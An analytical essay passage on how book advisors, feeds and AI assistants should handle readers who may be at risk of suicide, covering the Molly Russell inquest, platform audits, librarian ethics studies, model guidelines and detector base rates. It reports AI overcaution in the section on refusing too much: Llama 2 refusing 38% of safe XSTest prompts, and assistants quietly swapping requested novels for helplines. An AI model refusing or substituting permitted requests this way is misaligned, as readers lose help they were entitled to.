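Molly Russell was 14 when she died in November 2017. Andrew Walker, the coroner at her 2022 inquest, found in his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* that algorithms had produced "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which she had not requested. Some of the material romanticised self-harm, and some discouraged talking to people who might have helped. She was already depressed, and Walker concluded that the material had probably worsened her mental health and contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

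In her last six months she saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts, and 2,100 of them were about depression, self-harm or suicide, according to Malay Mail (2023). That is 13%, or about 11 a day. She presumably saw others that she did not react to. Each reaction would have made a system that learns from engagement more likely to send her similar posts.

An inquest can examine one person's life far more closely than a population study can, but it cannot show what would have happened to her with the same illness and a different feed. The phrase "more than minimal" also does not specify how large the contribution was.

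Campaigners have since tested what feeds show to teenagers, using accounts registered to a 15-year-old girl that had already engaged with material on suicide, self-harm and depression (Molly Rose Foundation, *Pervasive-by-design*, 2025). They judged 96% of the videos recommended on TikTok and 97% of those on Instagram Reels potentially harmful. The sample was 242 TikTok videos and 300 Reels, according to CARE's *Tik Tok and Instagram accused of targeting children* (2025). Both apps let teenagers give negative feedback on recommendations, as British rules require, but Molly Rose Foundation's *Suicide and self harm content still recommended at industrial scale* reports that they also offered an option to see more of the same.

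Molly's father set up the foundation, which campaigns for tighter regulation. Its percentages come from accounts set up to attract this material, and most teenagers' feeds would look different. The foundation also called the videos harmful "particularly if viewed cumulatively or in large amounts", so many of them might have seemed like ordinary sad videos to a teenager who saw only one.

Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) started with a milder interest, in sadness and mental health. Its researchers showed this interest on teenage accounts they had set up in France, and within three to four hours the accounts were getting videos that romanticised suicide. JURIST's *TikTok ‘rabbit holes’ still drive youth towards suicidal content* (2025) puts the number of accounts at three, which is enough to show that a feed can do this, but not how often it does. Neither audit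 could measure harm, because no teenager was watching.

### Dose, sequence and choice

A stream can differ from a book in three ways, which people often confuse even though each can occur without the others. Dose is how much of the same kind of material a person gets in a given time. Sequence is the order in which it arrives, and whether each item depends on the person's reaction to the last. Lack of choice means someone or something else picks the items.

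| Situation | High dose | Reactions shape the order | Person picks each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bereaved reader borrows one novel about suicide | No | No | Yes |
| A reader orders ten memoirs of anorexia at once | Yes | No | Yes |
| A teacher assigns a class a novel about suicide | No | No | No |
| An app suggests a darker novel after each one the reader finishes | Possibly | Yes | Yes, from what it offers |
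| A feed fills with despairing videos | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |

The evidence on dose comes mainly from news coverage. *The Tool for Evaluating Media Portrayals of Suicide (TEMPOS)* reports that rises in suicide tend to be proportionate to the volume, duration and prominence of coverage. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* lists guidelines that advise journalists not to repeat such stories unduly or make them the top story. But heavier coverage reaches more people, so a larger rise doesn't prove that the tenth report affects someone more than the first. Dose also can't simply mean time spent reading, since a long novel can keep a reader with a painful subject for ten hours.

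If repetition is the problem, a risk penalty on each item is a poor remedy, because it treats the first sad video of the day the same as the sixtieth. A limit on how many such videos a feed shows in a day would allow the first few and remove the rest. Nobody knows where to set that limit, but a designer could choose a cautious one without deciding that any single video is unacceptable.

Sequence matters because a story's meaning depends on what comes next. A novelist can follow a death with its effect on the family, and every reader who continues will reach that chapter. A feed has no such plan, so it may show thirty seconds of despair from a longer account of recovery, then show something similar because the viewer kept watching. Walker noted that Molly had seen a narrow view of her condition "without any counterbalance of normality".

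A reader who chooses a book has some idea of what is coming and a natural place to stop. The book can still do harm, as the eighteen respondents knew. But leaving out something a person hasn't asked for doesn't override a request, so a company needs less evidence of harm to stop promoting a video than to withhold a novel someone has asked for.

Experiments could separate these differences by using the same posts and varying only the number, the order, or who picks them. Recent trials have been simpler. *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025) reports an experiment in which posts about hope and recovery reduced suicidal thoughts, especially among people who started with more of them, and made people more willing to seek help. This is good evidence that the posts help, but the experiment did not test a feed that chose them. Stray and colleagues' reranked feeds did not improve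 wellbeing, but they were designed to reduce political hostility. We cannot tell from either result how much better a depressed teenager would feel if a feed stopped sending despairing videos.

### From association to demotion

Many people move quickly from "this content is associated with harm" to "so it should be recommended less". Written out, the argument has more steps:

1. People who see more of this content are worse off.
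2. Therefore, the content makes them worse off.
3. Therefore, showing less of it would make people better off overall.
4. Therefore, a recommender should show less of it.

Confounding can undermine the inference from the first step to the second. Till, Tran and colleagues (2014), in *Associations between Film Preferences and Risk Factors for Suicide*, surveyed 943 people and found that those with more risk factors tended to prefer sadder kinds of film. If 200 of 1,000 readers are depressed, and half of them choose sad novels along with an eighth of the others, then half of the novels' 200 readers will be depressed, compared with an eighth of everyone else. The novels will seem to quadruple the risk of depression even if they have no effect on anyone. A feed makes this worse by picking sad material for people who already linger on it. The content may still do harm, and unhappiness and reading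 can reinforce each other, but the association alone can't show either.

The third step leaves out the people whom the same content helps. Memoirs of eating disorders had high figures for both help and harm, and removing them would take something from both groups. Comparing the number of readers helped with the number harmed isn't enough, since one death would outweigh slight comfort to many readers. A designer also has to ask what people would turn to instead. Someone who can't find a truthful novel about suicide may read something gentler, or may go to a forum that romanticises it.

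Filters also hide videos that aren't harmful. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 videos that mention suicide romanticise it. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would hide 4,500 harmful videos and 9,500 others, including some of the coping stories that proved helpful in trials.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what each mistake costs. Let $p$ be the chance that an item would harm the person, $H$ the cost of showing it if it would, and $C$ the cost of withholding it if it wouldn't. Withholding is better on average when

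$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

For a video nobody asked for, $C$ is small because another video can replace it. If $H$ is 20 and $C$ is 1, the feed should drop the video once the chance of harm passes about 5%. If a reader has asked for a particular kind of novel and few others fit, $C$ might be 10, and the threshold rises to 33%. These values are invented, and estimating $p$ for a particular reader is also hard. But the gap between the thresholds explains how someone can favour strict limits on a teenager's feed and still hand an adult a harrowing book.

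The argument for showing less is therefore much stronger for a stream of despairing videos than for the novel the bereaved reader requested. But an app can turn that single request into a stream if it records the loan as an interest in suicide and fills the next month's suggestions with the subject.

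## Responding to a reader who may be in danger

A person asking for a book sometimes says something that suggests they may hurt themselves, and whoever is helping has to reply at once. Readers' advisory offers little guidance on how to respond. Lawrence notes that several influential writers on the service think advisors may consider only the effects a reader is looking for, which excludes any the reader hasn't thought of. Reference librarians have argued about dangerous requests since the 1970s, so most of the useful cases come from them.

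### Three tests with disguised researchers

In 1976 Robert Hauptman, then a library school student, went to six public and seven academic libraries and asked for information that would help someone build a bomb. Rootes (2003) writes in *INFORMATION ETHICS, A PHILOSOPHICAL APPROACH* that Hauptman tried to seem like a person of questionable character and made sure he was speaking to the reference librarian before asking. None of the 13 librarians refused on ethical grounds.

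Robert Dowd ran a similar test at the end of the 1980s with a question about illegal drugs. The librarians' responses varied, but nobody flatly refused, according to Ball and Oppenheim's *Attitudes of UK Librarians and Librarianship Students to Ethical Issues* (2005).

The test closest to the bereaved reader's request took place in Slovenian public libraries. Juznic, Urbanija and colleagues (2001), in *Excuse me, how do I commit suicide?*, asked for material on three subjects, including suicide. They assessed what staff said, how they behaved, and whether the material suited the request. The librarians were not shocked and did not seem to notice an ethical dilemma. Juznic and colleagues concluded that the problem was the quality of the service, not an ethical difficulty. This is partly right, though it sounds evasive for a question about suicide, because a librarian who finds out what a person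 needs gives better service and is also more likely to notice that something is wrong.

These tests are small, and the visitors were acting, so they can't show how staff treat someone in real distress. *Alternatives to Deception* describes an analysis of secret reference-desk tests in general that called the published results inconsistent and "nearly worthless", perhaps because researchers had not given every library the same test.

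Ball and Oppenheim surveyed 100 British librarians and 114 library students in 2003, and the answers were consistent with the tests. They asked whether a librarian may sometimes withhold a book, for instance from a violent-looking person who wants a guide to fighting and hints at using it on somebody. Among the librarians, 76% said no and 12% said yes. The students were slightly more cautious, and 20% said yes. Some respondents may have described an ideal librarian instead of themselves. Only 6% of the librarians approved of special treatment for any patron, but one respondent could not believe that any librarian didn't fast-track requests from friends.

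The public disagrees with librarians about at least one kind of book. An Illinois survey of 1,181 people, summarised on suicideinfo.ca, covered books that describe suicide methods. Two-thirds of the librarians thought such books should be available to anyone, but only 10% of the public agreed, and 71% of the public did not want them in the library at all. These findings concern manuals rather than novels, but a company that copied the librarians' rule would still be adopting one that most people reject where it is most dangerous.

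### The dispute over neutral service

Hauptman concluded that librarians were using neutrality to avoid responsibility. Someone who overheard a stranger planning to hurt people would feel obliged to do something, and on this view, working at a reference desk does not remove that obligation.

The usual reply is that librarians can't tell what people intend and should not try. Hauptman's test supports this reply better than it supports his own view, because he was a student doing research who looked suspicious on purpose. A librarian who refused him would have turned away a harmless person because of how he came across. A similar judgement led a manager to discipline one of Ball and Oppenheim's respondents for lending an adult with Down's syndrome a book about skin, which the manager thought inappropriate "for this person".

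Professional codes mostly favour neutrality. Under the ALA's code, librarians should not let their personal beliefs interfere with their work. *Ethical Issues in Reference* cites a comparison of codes from 28 countries, in which the most common principles included integrity, confidentiality and equal access to information.

Rosemary Ruhig Du Mont's article in Hauptman's *Ethics and the Dissemination of Information* (1991) helps explain why the dispute has lasted. Du Mont distinguishes librarians by whom they feel responsible to, from those who look after the collection to those who serve users and those who serve society as a whole. She found that advocates of a duty to society had produced no clear moral principle to support it. Responding to Hauptman's bomb request requires such a principle because the likely victims are people other than the user. When a suicidal reader makes a request,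 the person at risk is the user, so even a librarian who cares only about users has a reason to worry.

The argument about motives is a good reason not to guess someone's intentions from their clothes, manner or choice of subject, but it does not apply when the person has said what they intend to do. Its supporters often miss this limit. The 76% of librarians who would not withhold the fighting manual went further than the argument justifies, because the imagined patron had hinted at their intentions.

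### Asking, and offering help with the book

Librarians have options between handing over a book in silence and refusing it. In the 1980s Brenda Dervin and Patricia Dewdney developed "neutral questioning" for the reference interview. The librarian asks what led to the question and how an answer would help, but avoids "Why do you want to know?", which sounds like a demand for justification. An advisor could ask the bereaved reader, "What are you hoping this book will do?" The reader can decline to say and still get the titles. If help depended on the answer, people would learn to give whatever answer got them the book, and the librarian would lose the chance to hear from anyone who was in trouble.

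*Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi et al., 2014) reviewed 13 studies and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who had been asked about suicide. That doesn't show that a librarian would ask well, but fear that asking directly could put the idea into someone's head is a poor reason to say nothing to a person who already seems to be in danger.

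A librarian can also offer support alongside the material. In Ball and Oppenheim's survey, 66% of the librarians would order a diet book that reviewers considered bad for readers' health, and one suggested telling readers that experts had reservations. For the bereaved reader, this might mean recommending a novel and naming, once, a group for people who have lost someone to suicide.

Matthew Boylan, a reference librarian at the New York Public Library, describes in American Libraries a phone call from police about a 16-year-old girl who was threatening to kill herself. The police had only a library card to identify her. Boylan confirmed that the caller was a police officer and gave out her details, and she survived. Around 2010, he contacted the 12 largest public libraries in the United States and found that almost none had a specific policy on suicide threats. The policy he wrote for about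 2,500 staff had to fit on one side of an index card. If the danger is imminent, staff try to learn who and where the person is, and call 911. If it isn't, they still call 911 and also suggest a crisis line.

This advice is clear and usable when someone makes a threat. But Boylan also writes that staff should report any mention of suicide. If staff followed this literally, they would report the bereaved reader to the police for requesting a novel, and other readers would learn not to ask.

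Librarians' training can overlook responses other than restricting books or leaving them available. TH Köln's *Edili*, a database of teaching cases, includes one in which the head of a clinic asks a nearby library to remove its books on suicide, because patients might be tempted. Hermann Rösch, who wrote the case, considers three solutions. The library can take the books off the open shelves, which Rösch considers a mild form of censorship; remove them, which is plainly censorship; or leave them where they are, where vulnerable patients can still get them. All three concern where the books are kept, but the library could also agree with the clinic on what staff should do when a patient asks for one.

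Trauma-informed practice, which some libraries have borrowed from health and social services, starts by assuming that anyone at the desk may have been through something terrible, so staff don't need to find out who has. They explain what they are doing, offer choices, and avoid making people repeat a painful story. They would tell a bereaved reader plainly how each novel treats death and let the reader decide how much more to hear. This approach suits requests that contain nothing alarming, but it is less useful when someone needs emergency medical help.

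### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Companies that make conversational assistants have written longer instructions for these situations than most libraries have. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The 2025 version was close to the librarians' tradition. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI embraced intellectual freedom and said that no idea was off limits for discussion, as long as the model did not cause significant harm to the user or others. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gave autonomy and intellectual freedom as reasons not to let models act on their own view of what is good for people. Defenders of neutral service make much the same argument about librarians.

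In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, which the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents as a guide for situations that instructions don't cover. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the other four are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises what they mean. To minimise harm, a model should keep to firm safety limits and consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to people's circumstances and following relevant professional norms.

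It is not obvious which profession's norms apply to the bereaved reader. A librarian would find the novel, while a counsellor would want to know how the reader is coping. A new passage on context helps somewhat, because it covers how the model should use the rest of the conversation and any stored memories to understand what a person wants.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version much like the old one. He mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, this is a serious gap for book recommendations, where the common cases are difficult. The Spec also describes what OpenAI is aiming for, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) reports the company saying that its current models do not yet fully reflect the update.

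Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The company wants Claude to care about a person's long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate request, and also to respect choices that Claude would not make. When someone wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to themselves, Claude should generally favour their autonomy. The constitution lists lecturing, needless caveats, and refusing to engage with fiction among the failures of overcaution. But if someone's life is at risk, Claude must always refer them to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if the business that built the app has told it to stick to another subject. A user can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, provided there are no signs of risk.

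Anthropic also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and choosing the response that would be best for all of them, so the AI doesn't have to guess what one person intends. Nearly everyone who asks for an unsparing novel about suicide wants something to read, so it is best to recommend some novels. But if the conversation includes a plan to die, that group would probably include more people in danger.

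Both companies leave most of the weighing to the model. Anthropic gives a clearer answer for the bereaved reader, because choosing a harrowing book is legal and the reader bears the risk. Neither approach is neutral in the reference librarian's sense, since both companies want their models to respond to signs of danger without being asked.

### Refusing too much and missing danger

An assistant can fail by refusing a harmless request or by overlooking a real crisis, and a test that counts only one of these failures rewards models that make the other. For example, a model that refused every question containing the word "suicide" would never supply dangerous information, but it would be useless to a reader bereaved by suicide.

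Early chatbots often refused too much. For *XSTest* (2024), Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts that resembled dangerous ones. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them. McBain and colleagues (2025) tested for both unnecessary refusals and risky answers by asking three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had already rated the risk of each question. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the questions in the lowest risk group, and no chatbot directly answered any in the highest. For the questions in between, how often the chatbots answered did not meaningfully follow the clinicians' ratings. The bereaved reader's request probably belongs in that middle range.

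In *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025), Anthropic published figures for both failures and for longer conversations:

| Model | Responded appropriately to one message showing clear risk | Refused a harmless request | Responded appropriately over a longer conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 0.075% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 0.075% | 86% |

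Anthropic has since replaced all three models, so the trend is more informative than any single number. By late 2025, models almost always responded well to a single clear message, with very few needless refusals. Conversations with many turns were much harder, and they are closer to what a book assistant would face, since a reader may talk about plots for ten minutes before mentioning that they don't expect to be around to finish the series.

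On October 3, 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update developed with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced inadequate responses in conversations about distress by 65 to 80%. This reduction is relative, so if 10% of responses had been inadequate before, 2 to 3.5% still would be. On a set of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the company scored the updated model at 91%, up from 77%. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that was about 1.2 million people a week, so even a low failure rate would affect many of them.

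Counting refusals also misses cases where an assistant substitutes a different kind of book for the one requested. Suppose an assistant answers the bereaved reader with three helpline numbers, a paragraph about grief and a gentle novel set years after a death. A test that counts refusals would record a success, even though the reader had tried to rule out this substitution. A better test would check whether the suggested books fit the request and whether the reader could tell that the assistant had held something back.

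### The same words from two people

Two people might ask an assistant, "Which novels describe a suicide most realistically?", when one has said they are studying how novelists portray suicide and the other has just described a plan to die.

| Approach | The researcher | The person with a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral service | Gets the list | Gets the same list |
| Refusing the subject | Gets nothing | Gets nothing, including help |
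| Adding a crisis line to every answer | Gets the list and a number they don't need | Gets the list and a number |
| Responding to what each has said | Gets the list | Gets help with the danger first, and no list for now |

Only the last approach works for both the researcher and the person with a plan. Neutral service fails the person with a plan, and it can't be defended on the grounds that nobody can know a patron's motives, because this patron has explained them. A flat refusal fails both, since it withholds a list the researcher could find in any library and ends a conversation the other person may badly need. Adding a crisis line to every answer is better, but the person with a plan still gets books chosen for the realism of the death, and detailed accounts of a method are the feature of suicide stories that most deserves caution.

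The rule for how context should change an estimate of danger is simple. Let $D$ mean that the person is in immediate danger, $\bar D$ that they are not, and $c$ what else they have said:

$$\frac{P(D\mid c)}{P(\bar D\mid c)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(\bar D)}\times\frac{P(c\mid D)}{P(c\mid \bar D)}$$

The last fraction compares how often people in danger say such a thing with how often other people do. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask this question is in immediate danger, and half of those people would describe a plan, compared with one in 10,000 of the others (a novelist quoting a character, perhaps). A description of a plan then raises the chance of danger from 0.1% to about 83%. These numbers are invented, but the two requests would not be equivalent with any plausible numbers.

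The assistant should stop recommending books to the person with a plan and respond to what they have said. It should ask whether they are safe right now, urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line, and encourage them to get someone to stay with them. A librarian could fetch a colleague or wait with the person, but an assistant can usually only talk with them, which is a good reason not to end the conversation with a refusal. If the assistant has mistaken a novelist's dialogue for a real plan, the novelist can clear up the mistake in about a minute.

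The researcher should get the list without having to prove anything. People can lie about their purpose, but an adult doesn't need a purpose to read a novel, so there is little to gain by checking. But a claim to be doing research is not a reason to disregard a plan that the same person described five minutes earlier.

Most readers who worry an advisor will fall between these two cases. The bereaved reader might mention having barely slept since the funeral. If half of readers in danger and a tenth of other readers would say something like that, the chance of danger rises from 0.1% to only about 0.5%. That is far too low to justify withholding a novel, but asking a question is almost no burden. The advisor or assistant can suggest the unsparing novels, say which ones describe the method, and ask how the reader has been coping, then change the direction of the conversation if the answer is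 alarming.

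## Reading records and guesses about vulnerability

The bereaved reader chose to mention the sleepless nights. A recommender that keeps records might detect signs of vulnerability without being told, such as someone borrowing three books on grief in March, searching for a novel about suicide in April, and now reading at four in the morning. Protecting vulnerable readers requires knowing who they are, but librarians have long promised not to watch people read, and many libraries delete the record of a loan once the book is returned.

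### The promise of confidentiality

The ALA has treated patrons' reading as confidential since 1939. *Privacy*, an ALA document last amended in June 2025, extends this confidentiality to questions asked at the desk and to digital activity, and gives minors the same protection as adults. Laws in 48 US states protect library records, and the attorneys general of the other two have issued opinions recognising that these records are private.

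The main reason for the promise is that people explore ideas less freely when they fear exposure. Someone wondering whether to leave a marriage may want to read about it long before telling anyone.

The state can also demand any record that exists. The PATRIOT Act of 2001 let the American government obtain business records from suspected terrorists. Librarians feared that it would take patrons' records without reasonable suspicion, as a former ALA president recalled in a letter quoted by Common Dreams (2013). ALA's policy manual tells libraries to resist a subpoena until someone has shown good cause in court. It also tells them not to create unnecessary records and to dispose of those they no longer need, since a library can't hand over a loan history it has deleted.

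AI companies now get similar demands. Gizmodo describes what Forbes called the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI's user data. Investigators were trying to identify the suspected administrator of a child abuse website, who had told an undercover agent about some ChatGPT prompts that seemed unrelated to the crimes. Stanford CIS (2025), a centre for internet law, notes that this warrant concerned one specific user, but asks whether prosecutors will seek warrants that aren't limited in this way. According to Stanford CIS (2026), OpenAI requires a warrant before it discloses what users wrote, though OpenAI (2025) makes an exception for emergencies. The law firm Perkins Coie considers it an open question whether the American constitution protects conversations with chatbots.

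Reading a novel about suicide is legal, but officials may still obtain the reader's records. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) complained that the Department of Homeland Security had sent social media companies many subpoenas for data on people who criticised immigration enforcement.

### Evidence on chilling effects

In June 2013, news reports revealed that the US National Security Agency was monitoring internet use on a huge scale. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) compared views of 48 Wikipedia articles, on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, before and after the news. Average monthly views fell 19%, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

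When Penney then allowed for the existing trend, the immediate drop was about a third, or just under a quarter if he left out the article on Hamas, whose readership jumped during two conflicts in Gaza. Views also kept falling in the following months when he excluded that article, but the longer-term trend did not change significantly when he included it. The evidence is therefore stronger for a sudden drop than for a lasting one.

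The news could have affected anyone online, so the study had no true control group. Penney used other articles for comparison, and The Standard reports that views of articles about American security forces fell much less. He also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint. The chilling effect is probably real, but many people would keep reading.

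Someone looking for a novel about suicide may be less afraid of the government than of a parent, an employer or a police officer at the door. Penney's study can't show how many such readers would stop looking. But if a safety system frightened them away, it would no longer reach some of the people it was meant to protect.

### Guessing distress from behaviour

A recommender could try to infer distress from what people choose, how long they spend on it, or what they write. Choices are weak evidence, because a person who borrows five novels about suicide may be bereaved, in danger, or writing a dissertation.

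The time someone spends on an item is easy to record. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, a 2026 audit of TikTok, relied on watch time because it is the main signal behind the platform's recommendations. The audit used 30 new accounts that differed in their first search and in how long they watched videos about mental health. But watch time, like a click, doesn't show how a video affected someone. *SafeScreen* (2026), which proposes a way to screen videos for vulnerable people, points out that a video can calm one viewer and disturb another with the same diagnosis.

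Written messages are more informative than reading records. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), language models screen text for depression and anxiety about as accurately as systems trained for the purpose. But researchers seldom test them at the thresholds that matter to clinicians.

A detector's sensitivity is the share of people in crisis whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies that tried to predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, mostly from health records. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter meant to detect mental health crises in single messages. *Beyond Simulations*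 (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. In each of the last two studies, most of the researchers worked for the company that makes the product.

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions from health records (Spittal and colleagues) | 45–82% | 91–95% | 6–17% |
| Simulated messages (Nelson and colleagues) | 99% | 99% | 72%, if 2% of messages show a crisis |
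| A second set of messages (Nelson and colleagues) | 98% | 86% | 12%, if 2% of messages show a crisis |
| Conversations with Ash (Stamatis and colleagues) | 100% (6 of 6) | 99% | 55% (6 of 11) |

Spittal and colleagues reviewed the systems with the hardest task, forecasting what a person would later do, and judged the predictions too inaccurate for screening. Nelson and colleagues' filter only had to recognise a crisis in a message, and 91% of the simulated crisis messages stated the danger outright. On the second set, it wrongly flagged about one in seven ordinary messages.

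The Ash result comes from 600 randomly chosen conversations. Clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in only six of them, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. People also open a mental health app to talk about how they feel, whereas someone looking for a thriller has little reason to mention their feelings.

### One flag in four

Suppose a service has 10,000 readers and 2% of them are in crisis. Its detector has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

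| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not in crisis | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flagged readers, about one in four, are in crisis. The detector misjudges few readers overall, but false alarms outnumber correct flags because there are 49 readers not in crisis for every one who is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes the same point with a rare disease, for which even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If only 0.15% of readers were in crisis, in line with OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT, about one flag in 43 would be correct.

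Repeated checks would wrongly flag more readers. If the detector ran every week and its errors were independent, 93% of readers who were never in crisis would be flagged at least once in a year. In practice, the same readers would probably be flagged repeatedly, so the total would be lower, but someone who often reads bleak novels might be flagged every week.

What a service should do with a flag depends on what a mistake would cost. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, propose using it to reorder the list:

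$$\text{final}(i,u)=\max\left(0,\ \text{rel}_{i,u}-\alpha v_u\rho_i+\beta v_u\tau_i\right)$$

Here $\text{rel}_{i,u}$ is how well item $i$ suits person $u$, and $v_u$ is the person's estimated vulnerability, from 0 to 1. The item's risk is $\rho_i$, its power to calm or comfort is $\tau_i$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two adjustments. Suppose the bereaved reader's unsparing novel has a match of 0.91, a risk of 0.8 and a comfort score of 0.2, while a gentle comedy has a match of 0.65, a risk of 0.1 and a comfort score of 0.9. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.2, the novel ranks well ahead if the system estimates the reader's vulnerability at 0. If the estimate is 1, the comedy ranks first, by 0.81 to 0.79.

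Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues simulated this with a public set of film ratings, using a language model to score each film's risk and comfort. At maximum vulnerability, harmful films fell from 9.2% of the top ten to none, and comforting ones rose from 53% to 97%. The accuracy score fell by about a third, from 0.220 to 0.150, which the researchers call a slight loss. Because no public data link viewing histories to diagnoses, the simulation assigned people a level of vulnerability. It therefore shows that the formula reorders films as intended, but not that a platform could identify vulnerable viewers or that the new recommendations would make them feel better.

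If a service used this method with the detector above and did not tell readers, it would alter the lists of 490 readers who were not in crisis. They could not correct the mistake because they would not know about it. The 160 readers in crisis would get more comedies without anyone asking how they were.

With the invented numbers used earlier, withholding a requested novel makes sense only if the chance of harm is above 33%. If the novel would harm half of the readers in crisis and nobody else, a flagged reader has about a 12% chance of being harmed. That is too low to justify withholding the novel, but above the 5% threshold for dropping a despairing video the reader didn't request.

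A gentle offer of help would do much less harm. The service could give the reader the novel and mention a group for people who have lost someone to suicide. Most of the 490 would lose a few seconds. Some might still wonder what prompted the offer, or have to explain it to someone who saw the screen. The service could avoid this by showing the same line beside every novel about suicide, whoever is looking. Spittal and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals assess the needs of every patient treated for self-harm and offer all of them aftercare, instead of sorting them by predicted risk.

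### Ways to know less

A book assistant could use only what the reader says in the current conversation, much as a librarian does, and build no profile. In the Ash study, clinicians confirmed 80 conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the app's separate safety classifier had missed, but the chatbot itself had provided crisis resources in 77 of them. This is encouraging for the conversation-only approach, although a mental health chatbot, unlike a book assistant, is designed for such conversations.

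But some dangers become clear only across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a compromise in which a model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and doesn't use them for general personalisation. In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 39%. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. The announcement doesn't specify how long ChatGPT keeps the summaries or whether users can read and correct them.

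A recommender could instead make the guess on the reader's own phone and never send it to the company. This would protect the guess from a breach or subpoena at the company, but not from someone who gets hold of the phone. It would not make the guess more accurate. If the phone reported which books it had displayed, the company might still infer the guess, because an unusually cheerful list would be a clue.

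Readers can also set their own limits. They might block a subject until the summer, ask for a warning before any detailed account of a death, or turn off suggestions after eleven at night. The StoryGraph's opt-in warnings already work roughly this way. The reader knows about the limit and can lift it, and nobody has to infer a diagnosis. But people in a crisis may not think to set limits, and people who want to get worse won't set them. A list of subjects to avoid can also be as revealing as a loan history, so it needs the same protection.

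Many large platforms build profiles of their users by default to choose what appears in their feeds. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling, such as a list in date order. Platforms don't have to make this version the default, so a person who never looks for the setting will usually keep the profiled one.

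ALA holds libraries to a stricter standard and wants them to leave all nonessential data collection off until a patron opts in. In its AI guidance, it recommends that local policies forbid staff from entering borrowing histories, reading histories or reference conversations into an AI system without formal approval for that use. Approval should involve privacy and security reviews, and limits on how long the vendor keeps the data and whether it can train on them. If a library can't find out what a system does with data, ALA says the library should delay, limit, refuse or stop using it. Under such a policy, a librarian could not paste a patron's borrowing history into an unapproved chatbot, even to get recommendations for that patron.

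### When ignoring the signs is negligent

Unlike a library that has deleted its loan records, a company that keeps years of searches and conversations can overlook a warning in its records. Its critics have a good argument that ignoring clear signs of danger would be negligent. Suppose someone tells an assistant on Monday that they plan to die, and on Tuesday asks for novels that portray suicide realistically. If the assistant remembers from Monday that they like Scandinavian crime fiction but ignores the plan, the company can hardly defend this as respect for privacy.

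The argument is also strong against feeds. A system that sends someone more despairing videos because they watched the last ones is already acting on a sign of possible distress, even if no one at the company calls it that. If the company refused on privacy grounds to use the same data to protect that person, only the harmful use would remain.

A duty to act on clear signs that a reader is vulnerable does not require a company to search for faint ones. A duty to search would give every bookshop a reason to collect as much as possible about its customers' state of mind, and most of its alarms would be false. A company could also delete data to escape responsibility. That is reasonable if it also gives up the commercial use of the data, but not if it keeps the history for advertising and discards only the warnings.

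Librarians make exceptions to confidentiality too, as Boylan did when he gave police the details of the girl who had threatened to kill herself. He acted on her threat and did not need to know what she had been reading.

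## Which of a librarian's duties carry over to an AI recommender

Boylan had to weigh the girl's privacy against her life, but he at least knew that he owed her privacy, because librarians had settled that decades earlier. What an AI recommender owes a reader is much less settled. One answer is that it owes whatever a readers' advisor would. The case for this is an argument from analogy:

1. An AI recommender stands to a reader as a readers' advisor does. It has more information about the books, and the reader relies on it to choose among them.
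2. An advisor's duties come from that relation and not from employment by a library.
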